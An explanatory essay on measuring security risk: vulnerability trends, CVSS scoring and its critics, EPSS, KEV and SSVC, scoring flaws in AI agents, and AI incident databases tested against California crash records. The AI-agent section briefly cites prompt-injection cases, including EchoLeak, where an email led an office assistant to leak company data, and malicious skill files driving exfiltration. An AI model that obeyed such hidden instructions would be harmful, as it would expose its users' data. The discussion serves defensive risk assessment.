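Suppose there were 12 reports over 96 months. At a steady rate, their average time would be about month 48. If the average is month 32, then U = (32 − 48) ÷ (96 ÷ 12) = −2. A steady rate would produce a value that low only about 2% of the time, so the rate has probably fallen.

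The result for OpenBSD has held up. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. It found that both products became more secure with age, although the newer code was not necessarily better than the old. Rescorla's result doesn't contradict this, because it failed to rule out a constant rate but didn't establish one, and dating every flaw makes a decline easier to detect.

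A trend like this is informative only if the study follows the same body of code and keeps the same rules for what counts as one vulnerability. Following the same code requires knowing when each flaw entered it. When someone finds a flaw, others often look for similar ones nearby, so Ozment combined clearly dependent discoveries into a single event. Otherwise, one idea that led to many discoveries in the final year could make the software's quality appear to have dropped sharply.

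The hardest condition to meet is constant search effort. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) studied vulnerability fixes in three products and found that for two of them, Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A falling count might therefore mean only that people have lost interest. Suppose reports about a product fall from 30 a year to 15 while the time researchers spend on it falls from 600 hours to 200. The count has halved, but researchers find 7.5 flaws per 100 hours instead of 5, so flaws have become easier to find.

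Nobody records the hours spent searching for vulnerabilities in most products, and AI has made those hours harder to interpret, since an hour of searching finds far more in 2026 than it did in 2006. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) attributes a surge in Linux's count to AI models analysing its code. A trend line would make Linux look suddenly less secure in 2026, although the main change was in the searching. Ozment warned in 2007 that a new tool for finding vulnerabilities could quickly make such estimates obsolete.

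His alternative was to measure the price of a flaw. A vendor or customer would offer a reward for the first new vulnerability in a product and raise it until someone claimed it. A high price would attract more searchers, so a price that stayed high would mean many people had tried and failed. Unlike a count, this corrects for search effort. But it would measure how hard flaws are to find, and a buyer would still need to know how much damage they could do.

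## CVSS: from severity score to order of repair

Severity scores try to measure how bad each vulnerability is, which a count leaves out. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an American non-profit. It rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and many companies fix the highest-rated ones first. This should work better than treating all vulnerabilities alike, but only if the scores are consistent and attackers tend to use high-scoring ones.

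### Computing a base score

To produce a base score, someone reads a description of the flaw and picks a value for each of eight metrics. In version 3.1, from 2019, seven of the metrics have numerical weights:

| Metric | What it describes | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success needs special conditions | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
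| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a victim must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | Harm to secrecy, accuracy and access | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The eighth metric, Scope, records whether an attack can do harm beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it can't, the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* are:

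- combined impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- impact = 6.42 × combined impact
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

The scorer rounds the result up to one decimal place, and a flaw with no impact scores 0.

In a flaw like EchoLeak, where an email made Microsoft's office assistant leak company data, the attacker works over the network, needs no special conditions or account, and doesn't need the victim to click. The exploitability score is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. If the only harm is a serious loss of secrecy, the combined impact is 0.56, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The two scores add up to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. CVSS rates this High, the label for scores from 7.0 to 8.9. Scores from 9.0 are Critical.

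Another scorer could reasonably say that the assistant exposed data held in other systems, so the scope changes, and that the attacker could also tamper with a little of what the user sees. The combined impact rises to 0.657, and different formulas apply:

- impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717
- base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

The same flaw is now rated Critical. Neither scorer made an arithmetic mistake, and a reader could not tell from the flaw's description which of them is right.

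Version 4.0, from 2023, removes Scope. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows that scorers rate harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately, which gives six impact metrics, and distinguish between passive and active involvement by the victim. The version also replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' comparisons of groups of similar metric combinations, with small adjustments within each group. Scorers can add information about current threats and a particular company's network. Anything left blank takes the most severe value, according to FIRST's version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

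### The critique from Carnegie Mellon

The best-known criticism of CVSS is *Towards Improving CVSS*, a December 2018 paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). They argued that too many organisations use base scores to determine their risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. In a 2022 summary in *Cybersecurity Risk*, tmart234 adds that the score leaves out context and material consequences, such as whether a flaw threatens life or property. The same flaw gets the same base score whether it is in a hospital's drug pumps or a spare test machine.

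The SEI researchers also objected that the group behind CVSS has not justified its formula either formally or empirically, and Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) repeat the objection in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. The table of weights doesn't explain why a network attack should count 0.85 or why the impact should be multiplied by 6.42. The drafting of version 2 supports the complaint. Geer and Roytman (2013), in *Measuring vs. Modeling*, quote a message from that process whose writer was adjusting the numbers by "trial and error" to spread the scores out and give the worst combination a perfect 10.

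A related problem is that CVSS does arithmetic on None, Low and High, which are ordered categories with no defined distance between them. Suppose one flaw does low harm to secrecy, accuracy and access, while another does high harm to secrecy alone, and both are as easy to exploit as EchoLeak. The published weights give the first flaw 7.3 and the second 7.5. If Low counted 0.25 instead of 0.22, the first would score 7.6 and rank higher. Both weights keep Low between None and High, so the ranking depends on a choice that the order of the categories can't justify. Dave Aitel, a security researcher, made the same objection in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), which describes CVSS as a buggy way of squeezing complex qualitative data onto a number line.

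NIST, the US standards agency, has since tested the formula against the opinions of the people who maintain it, because the equation has unintuitive features that the specification doesn't justify (NIST, 2022). In the draft of the study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, version 3 scores differed from the nearest scores fully consistent with those opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is fairly good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, since arbitrary weights would be unlikely to fit so well. But it doesn't show that the maintainers' judgement matches the harm that attacks do. Score differences as small as the 0.2 points in the example above should also count for little.

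People apply the metrics inconsistently, too. Of 59 CVSS users who scored the same vulnerabilities on two occasions, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Ratings changed even for some of the most common types of flaw. It isn't clear that training solves this. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) used thirty vulnerabilities sampled from the hundred that CVSS's designers had used to define the standard, and found that the assessors' particular mix of skills mattered more than how specialised or experienced they were.

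Inconsistent scoring matters most near a cutoff. Spring and colleagues note that CVSS scores are supposed to be accurate to within half a point, and calculate that a flaw scored 8.9, which is rated High, therefore has a 40% chance of really being Critical. A company that fixes Critical flaws this week and High flaws next month would leave it until next month despite that chance.

### Do attackers use the flaws that score highly?

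Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared CVSS scores (version 2, then current) with signs of real attacks. They took 49,599 entries from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's version of the CVE list with scores attached, and used records from the antivirus company Symantec to identify 1,277 vulnerabilities that attackers had used. Dividing the number of exploited vulnerabilities in each score range by the number of NVD entries in that range gives a rough share exploited.

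| CVSS score | Vulnerabilities | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or higher | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| All | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

High scores are informative, since a vulnerability that scored at least 9 was nearly seven times as likely to appear in Symantec's records of exploited vulnerabilities as one that scored below 6. But more than nine in ten of the vulnerabilities that scored at least 9 did not appear in those records, and about half of the exploited vulnerabilities scored below 9.

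These totals might mislead, because Symantec may watch some kinds of software more closely than others. Allodi and Massacci therefore ran a case-control study, a design that doctors used to link smoking with lung cancer. They compared the exploited vulnerabilities, which were the cases, with random samples of NVD vulnerabilities that had similar types of impact, and repeated the sampling 400 times. In the typical sample, attackers had used 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities that scored 6 or higher (5%) and 4 of the 289 that scored lower (1.4%).

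Allodi and Massacci call the difference of about 3.5 percentage points a negligible reduction in risk, and compare it with the 43% reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt. This comparison is too harsh, because so few vulnerabilities are exploited that no rule could produce a large difference in percentage points unless it selected a very small group. In relative terms, the higher-scoring vulnerabilities were 3.6 times as likely to be exploited. Matching the samples by impact also makes the test severe, since impact is a large part of the score.

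More damagingly, they found that 92% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the matched samples scored 6 or higher, but so did 76% of the unexploited ones. The score was therefore a poor way to decide which vulnerabilities could wait. One reason is that almost all vulnerabilities scored between 8 and 10 on the exploitability part of the score, whether or not anyone attacked them.

Knowing whether an exploit was on sale helped much more. Allodi and Massacci also collected vulnerabilities from exploit kits, which are ready-made attack tools that criminals buy. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of these vulnerabilities, compared with 2% of those that were not in a kit and had no published demonstration. Symantec's records mostly cover mass attacks on ordinary users, so the result may not hold for spies who choose a single target.

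### Fixing everything scored 7 or higher

A common rule is to fix every vulnerability with a score of at least 7. We can work out how well it performs using precision, the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, and recall, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ share selected

Suppose a company faces 10,000 vulnerabilities, of which attackers will exploit 1.4%, VulnCheck's share for 2026. Suppose also that the rule selects the same percentages of the company's vulnerabilities as it did in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*: 50.7% of all scored vulnerabilities and 74.6% of those exploited over the next 30 days.

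| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 7 or higher | 104 | 4,966 | 5,070 |
| Score below 7 | 36 | 4,894 | 4,930 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Recall is 104 ÷ 140, or about 74%. Precision is 104 ÷ 5,070, or 2.1%, so the company makes about 49 repairs for each exploited vulnerability it fixes. Picking 5,070 vulnerabilities at random would have included 71 exploited ones on average. The rule therefore finds 33 more than chance, but it requires fixing half the list.

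The rule selects so many vulnerabilities that its precision would be only 2.8% even if all 140 exploited ones scored 7 or higher. If the company raised the cutoff to 9, it would fix about 1,420 vulnerabilities and catch 67 of the 140, given the proportions in Allodi and Massacci's data. Precision would rise to 4.7%, but the company would miss more than half of the exploited vulnerabilities.

Empirical Security puts the precision of the 7-or-higher rule at 6%, about three times the result of this calculation. The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate. The company had evidence of attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, or about 5% of the 239,000 in its comparison. Precision figures from studies that define "exploited" differently can't be compared directly.

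Precision doesn't measure the value of a fix either, since a company might rightly fix a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use if an attack would be ruinous, as with the online shop's email assistant. The calculation also treats all 10,000 vulnerabilities as present on the company's machines and equally easy to fix. Still, it shows that a High rating by itself is weak evidence that anyone will attack.

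### The maintainers' reply

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, itself says that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk" (quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*). FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* describes the base score as a reasonable worst case across different environments, which makes it a starting point. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that a proper risk analysis also needs the optional metrics and outside information about exposure and threats. One reply in the mailing-list discussion of the SEI paper blamed management, rather than CVSS, when agencies use the score in isolation.

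This is a fair defence of the people who designed CVSS. One critic, Art Manion of the SEI, who presented *Desperately Seeking Severity* in 2017, had himself contributed to CVSS and belonged to the group that maintains it.

The defence is weaker as a description of practice. Allodi and Massacci quote a US government protocol under which organisations were to use base scores to help prioritise repairs. Security rules for companies that handle card payments go further. A company fails a scan from outside its network if the scan finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher. According to Risk Based Prioritization, more than 96% of CVEs score at least 4. A company following such rules can't treat the base score as one factor among many.

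Nor do the optional metrics change version 3.1 scores by much. The adjustment for current threats is a multiplication:

adjusted score = base score × exploit maturity × remediation level × report confidence

If nobody has shown that a flaw can be exploited, CVSS multiplies its score by an exploit maturity weight of 0.91. A base score of 9.8 falls only to 9.0, which is still Critical. If an official fix is also available and the report of the flaw is unconfirmed, the additional weights of 0.95 and 0.92 lower the score to 7.8, which is still High. The 9% reduction for exploit maturity is too small to reflect the difference in the likelihood of attack, since Allodi and Massacci found that vulnerabilities in exploit kits were 36 times as likely to be attacked as those without any public exploit.

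### Forecasts, lists of attacks and decision trees

Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates this probability every day from information such as published exploit code, online discussion and records of past attacks. The first version had 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet, while the third had about 1,500.

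Empirical Security, whose staff help to build EPSS, compared EPSS version 4 with the 7-or-higher rule at about the same recall. EPSS selected 6% of vulnerabilities, compared with 50.7% for the rule. In the example above, the company would make about 600 repairs instead of 5,070 to stop the same 104 attacks, and precision would rise from 2.1% to 17%.

Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking accuracy score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS and supplied these figures itself, so an independent test is better evidence.

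Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS using the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA records vulnerabilities that attackers have used. They reconstructed each vulnerability's CVSS and EPSS version 4 scores as they stood 30 days after its publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. They then checked which of these CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

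| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Chosen by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

Of the vulnerabilities in the 2025 group that CISA later listed, EPSS found three times as many as CVSS and eight times as many as random choice would be expected to find. Its precision in that group was only 0.83%. The 2026 group is too small to show a difference either way. In both groups, the two systems together missed more than half of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed. EPSS is therefore a real improvement over CVSS, but much less impressive for recent vulnerabilities than its developers' figures suggest. Many of the vulnerabilities in those figures are years old and have a history of attacks to learn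 from.

The test also shows why a severity score can't produce an order of repair by itself. CVSS has at most 101 possible scores, so many vulnerabilities share the same one. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the network, with high harm of all three kinds, gets 9.8. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities tied at that score for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest, and CVSS found 5. Other choices would have given between 3 and 9, still below EPSS's 16. For the 2026 group, the range is 1 to 5, and which system does better depends on the tie-breaking rule. A company that fixes "the top 5% by CVSS" is therefore relying mostly on a tie-breaking rule, which it may never have chosen.

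The results also depend on who supplied the scores. Companies that report flaws and other outside organisations scored 63% of the vulnerabilities in the 2025 group, the NVD's own analysts scored 20%, and the rest had no score. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored the outside scores, they found one vulnerability using CVSS instead of five. In April 2026 NIST said it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation assigning the CVE identifier had provided one, so reliance on outside scores is likely to grow.

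CVSS and EPSS came to disagree about CVE-2025-68613 within a month of its publication. After a week, it had an outside CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems selected it. By day 30, the NVD had scored it 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list, while its EPSS probability had risen to 64%. CISA listed it as exploited in March 2026.

KEV lists vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks instead of predicting attacks, so a defender who finds a listed vulnerability on an important machine has a good reason to fix it immediately. But CISA listed only 132 of the roughly 39,900 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025, 92 within 30 days of publication and 40 in the following 180 days. That is 0.3%, compared with VulnCheck's 1.4%. Absence from KEV doesn't show that a vulnerability is safe, and the listing date isn't the date of the first attack.

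A list of known attacks also doesn't show how widespread each one is. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and that fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations. Neither KEV nor EPSS measures the harm to a particular company.

The SEI researchers' proposed replacement, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), puts that harm back into the assessment. It is a decision tree, a fixed series of questions whose answers lead to an action. The questions include whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is and how badly an attack could affect safety or the organisation's work. Software makers and their customers use different trees because they make different decisions. In one example from Spring and colleagues, nobody has exploited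 the flaw, each target holds little of value, the attack is laborious, and the effects on the system and on safety are limited. These answers lead to a recommendation to defer the repair.

SSVC avoids arithmetic on categories, and anyone can trace the reason for a decision. People still have to use judgement to choose the answers and decide which action each combination should lead to. SSVC divides vulnerabilities into a handful of priorities, so it leaves more ties than CVSS, although it isn't meant to rank vulnerabilities within a priority. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need testing. The case for SSVC rests on its clarity and attention to context, because there are no results like those for EPSS to show that it prevents more attacks.

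### When attack data is wrong

EPSS and KEV are only as good as the evidence that attacks took place. Verizon's widely read 2016 *Data Breach Investigations Report* listed ten vulnerabilities that supposedly accounted for 85% of successful exploit traffic on the internet. One of them was FREAK, a flaw that lets an attacker weaken the encryption between a browser and a website.

Security specialists found this hard to believe. *The DBIR's 'Forest' of Exploit Signatures*, from the security company Trail of Bits, explains why. To use FREAK, an attacker has to intercept a connection between a vulnerable browser and a vulnerable website, then break a weak encryption key at a cost of about $75 per session. The attacker gets the contents of that session but no control over either computer. Many other attacks were cheaper and gave the attacker more.

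The list came from Kenna Security, a company that helped businesses prioritise vulnerabilities. Kenna counted a successful exploitation when a scanner reported the vulnerability, a network monitor raised an alert about it, and there was some later sign of a break-in. Each step can go wrong. Scanners report flaws that aren't there, and monitors raise alerts for harmless traffic. According to critics cited by Trail of Bits, typical alerts for FREAK detected only that a program offered weak encryption, not that anyone had attacked it. A spike in Kenna's FREAK data also coincided with a University of Michigan project that was scanning the whole internet for the flaw. Kenna had probably counted the researchers' harmless scans as successful attacks.

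Kenna's chief data scientist, Michael Roytman, had said that similar criticism of the previous year's report came from different ideas of "successful exploitation". Kenna's chief executive later acknowledged that the company had not checked the 2016 analysis against its own product, which rated FREAK at 25 out of 100. Verizon also published an apology, and its 2017 report had no chapter from Kenna.

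The dispute is relevant to other evidence against CVSS. In 2013, Geer and Roytman used a similar combination of scans and alerts to show that CVSS predicted breaches badly. In their data, a vulnerability with a version 2 score of 10 had a 3.5% chance of an observed breach, one with a score of 7 had a 0.07% chance, and one with a score of 5 had a 1.2% chance. The higher rate at 5 than at 7 may reflect attackers' preferences or false alarms. Their weekly count of breaches ranged from 157 to 754,588, which is easier to explain by changes in scanning or a noisy alert than by changes in the number of successful attacks.

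EPSS is also trained partly on what security products detect, so it could pick up errors of this kind. The most useful feature of Martinuz and Ceravolo's test is therefore that it checks EPSS against CISA's catalogue instead of the data that EPSS's developers collect. EPSS kept its advantage in the 2025 group when tested this way.

### Scoring flaws in AI systems

OWASP, the non-profit behind the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, has been developing a severity score for AI agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.5, from 2025, combines a CVSS base score with ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, memory and access to tools.

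These features matter because a hidden instruction in an email does more damage if the assistant that reads it can send files without asking. AIVSS therefore partly answers the complaint that CVSS ignores context. But rating a feature at 0.5 assumes that partial autonomy adds exactly half as much danger as full autonomy, and exactly as much as partial use of memory. AIVSS repeats CVSS's arithmetic on ordered categories, with ten more categories. Scorers' disagreements over the base score also carry over. In the EchoLeak example, two scorers would start 1.8 points apart before considering the agent. Spring and colleagues predicted in general terms that systems which add metrics to CVSS would inherit its inconsistency.

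CVSS has been criticized for failing to predict attacks. Checking whether AIVSS has the same flaw is harder, because there is little to compare its scores with. KEV and EPSS cover only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers, and many attacks on AI systems, including Zenity's theft of data from a customer-service agent, don't involve one.

Attack Complexity fits AI systems badly too. It has only two values, whereas attacks on language models often work only some of the time. In Yang and colleagues' study of malicious skill files, Exfiltration attempts succeeded far more often against Gemini than against Qwen. A scorer could reasonably rate Attack Complexity as Low for both agents, which would hide the difference. A measured success rate, with a description of the test, would be more informative.

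SSVC probably transfers best because it doesn't need a CVE identifier or a formula. Its definition of a vulnerability covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, which includes an assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email. The owner of the invented online shop could use an SSVC decision tree to decide that an assistant needs attention now because it reads strangers' messages and can reach the customer database, even though few people have attacked it.

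## AI incident databases: a test against mandatory crash reports

People trying to tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous often count incidents instead of flaws or techniques. This seems to measure risk more directly, because an incident should involve harm or a near miss. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a count, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions.

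### How a news story becomes an entry

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which had reached entry number 1,828 by November 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one.

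The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically identifies AI incidents and hazards in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident (harm happened), a hazard (harm could plausibly happen) or unrelated.

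The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026, and the OECD gave the total as about 19,565 in early December. The monitor grew by roughly 29 entries a day between those dates, about 18 times as fast as the AI Incident Database grew between May and July.

Most of this gap comes from different counting rules. The OECD's entries for 10 November include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Both count towards the total as hazards, although nobody had yet been harmed. The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial can therefore produce several entries.

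The volunteers' database depends more on what its editors have time for. According to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search through older local coverage, which led to 12 consecutive entries about Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was worthwhile because the international press had largely ignored these cases, but a ranking of countries by number of incidents would now place Kosovo misleadingly high.

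The OECD calls its monitor a "media discourse monitor" and says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, also sorts entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Using shares corrects for growth in AI news, but the share of incidents can fall without anyone being safer, for example if newspapers write twice as much about AI companies' stock prices.

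### Three things that move the count

The number of entries in a database is the product of three quantities:

entries = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure is again the amount of use, such as miles driven. The formula assumes that each reported harm gets one entry, which is often false, and it leaves out severity.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice.

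| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Database entries | 10 | 20 | × 2 |

The number of entries doubles, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should be reassured by the second row. A health service that has to treat the victims should care more about the third, which has grown by a quarter. Neither of them can learn what they need from the last row, and the first and fourth rows are usually unknown. (Jailbreak collections have a similar gap, because they rarely record how many attempts failed.)

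American crash data show the same pattern. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports for automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, in records that companies must file with the federal road safety agency. They estimate that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crash reports therefore rose 1.9-fold while crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The weak point is the mileage for 2025, which was extrapolated from totals published by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. The extrapolation uses the average of two figures for Waymo's share of all automated driving, 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and 68% about 7.5. The rate falls in either case, so the conclusion is fairly safe, though the exact rate is uncertain.

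### Seventy-five incidents against California's records

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether news-based entries alone can reveal such changes. They used 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four incidents, 57% had none, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event.

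The comparison data came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report a collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, so neither number depends on news coverage.

Public health agencies also work with incomplete counts, and during an epidemic they often classify its phase instead of estimating the exact number of infections. Abraham and colleagues borrowed this idea and defined six phases:

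- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated (common, with no effective controls)
- endemic and mitigated (still occurring, but contained)
- rare and mitigated

A fixed rule assigned each month to a phase, based on how far its count was from the average and whether counts were rising. The rule was applied separately to the database's incidents and the DMV's collisions, and the resulting phases were compared to see how often they agreed.

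The phases matched in 15.3% of months. To interpret a figure like this, we need to know how often two unrelated series would agree by luck. If two doctors each call 90% of patients healthy at random, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having examined anyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was 9.7%, so:

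κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database's incidents therefore gave almost no information about the phase in the DMV's records. The monthly counts from the two sources were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Shifting one series to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

The test is somewhat harsher than it looks, because 46 of the 85 months compared could never match. The database had no incidents in those months, while the DMV received at least one collision report every month. Abraham and colleagues date the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the count of 85 must be wrong. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. Counting only these months would raise kappa to roughly 0.15, assuming the DMV's phases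 were distributed in the same way. That is still poor agreement, and leaving out the empty months favors the database, since the DMV received collision reports in all of them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two sources cover different things. The 75 incidents include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver supervising, while the DMV's collisions include minor bumps that no newspaper would report. The sources would disagree somewhat even if journalists covered every serious crash. The count is still unreliable, because someone who has only the database can't tell how its coverage differs from the crashes on the roads they care about.

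The AI Incident Database failed most clearly in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the DMV's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the average level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, but a regulator relying only on the database would not have seen that Cruise's cars had left the road.

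Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven for the four years with suitable data. They found 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate fell while the raw count stayed flat, which they take as a sign that growing use explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the decline could easily have occurred by chance (p = 0.27), and they divided incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

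Severity labels did not help much either. The database rated the overall impact of 72 of the 75 incidents as negligible or minor and rated none as severe, even though people died in some of them. Abraham and colleagues suspect that this rating measures regulatory or social impact instead of injury.

### What expert readers recovered

Abraham and colleagues then read the entries themselves. They removed the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising, and concentrated on California, where three events stood out. In February 2016, a car from Waymo, then part of Google, collided with a bus. This was the first sign in the database of self-driving cars in the state. In June 2022, a Cruise car was in a crash that injured several people, and the entry showed that a second company was now operating there. The dragging incident in October 2023 marked Cruise's exit.

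The statistical search for sudden shifts found three in the incident database. Two matched shifts in the DMV's records to the month (February 2021 and November 2024), but the search found nothing around the time Cruise stopped. A reader who knows the industry can infer from one article about the suspension that Cruise's collisions will stop.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for expert panels in general, because Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves after analysing the DMV's records, and no independent panel repeated it. They say the reading identified two of the most important shifts in those records. The nearest shifts were in December 2021, six months before the 2022 crash, and August 2023, two months before the dragging.

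This interpretation also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. If that is wrong, the method would miss the most important change, a software update that makes every mile riskier. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

### Deepfakes, where there is nothing to check against

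Nobody has to report making a deepfake, so there is no equivalent of the DMV's records. Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. In place of miles driven, they used the number of GitHub stars (public bookmarks) on eight deepfake programs, and gave older stars less weight. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

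The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted signal jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. Nearly all of the many settings tested showed a quiet period followed by an elevated one. The paper concludes that deepfakes had become endemic and unmitigated, and that the signal is robust enough to justify using it to inform expert judgement.

A result can hold up when the settings change and still be wrong, and this general approach had just failed the only test available. GitHub stars show how many programmers noticed a tool, not how many fake videos people made with it. The model also included a smooth curve for growth over time, so the adjusted signal shows how far each month departs from that curve rather than directly measuring how dangerous deepfakes are.

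The details are less stable than the overall pattern. Dividing the data into five periods instead of three puts the jump in January 2023. It also makes the last eight months a separate period, which had the most incidents per month of any period (13.2). Because the number of stars had grown so much, the adjusted signal for those months was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents, which a policymaker would need to know.

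Careful wording matters here because people act on it. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026 stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a "study", which was actually a blog post, had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst specify exactly what to count. Their monitoring questions have four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. "Are chatbots causing more self-harm?" becomes a question about conversations between American users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The analyst then estimates how many of these conversations in a calendar year (timeframe) involve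 the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it (risk event).

The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, from the best evidence available, and places the result in one of four categories:

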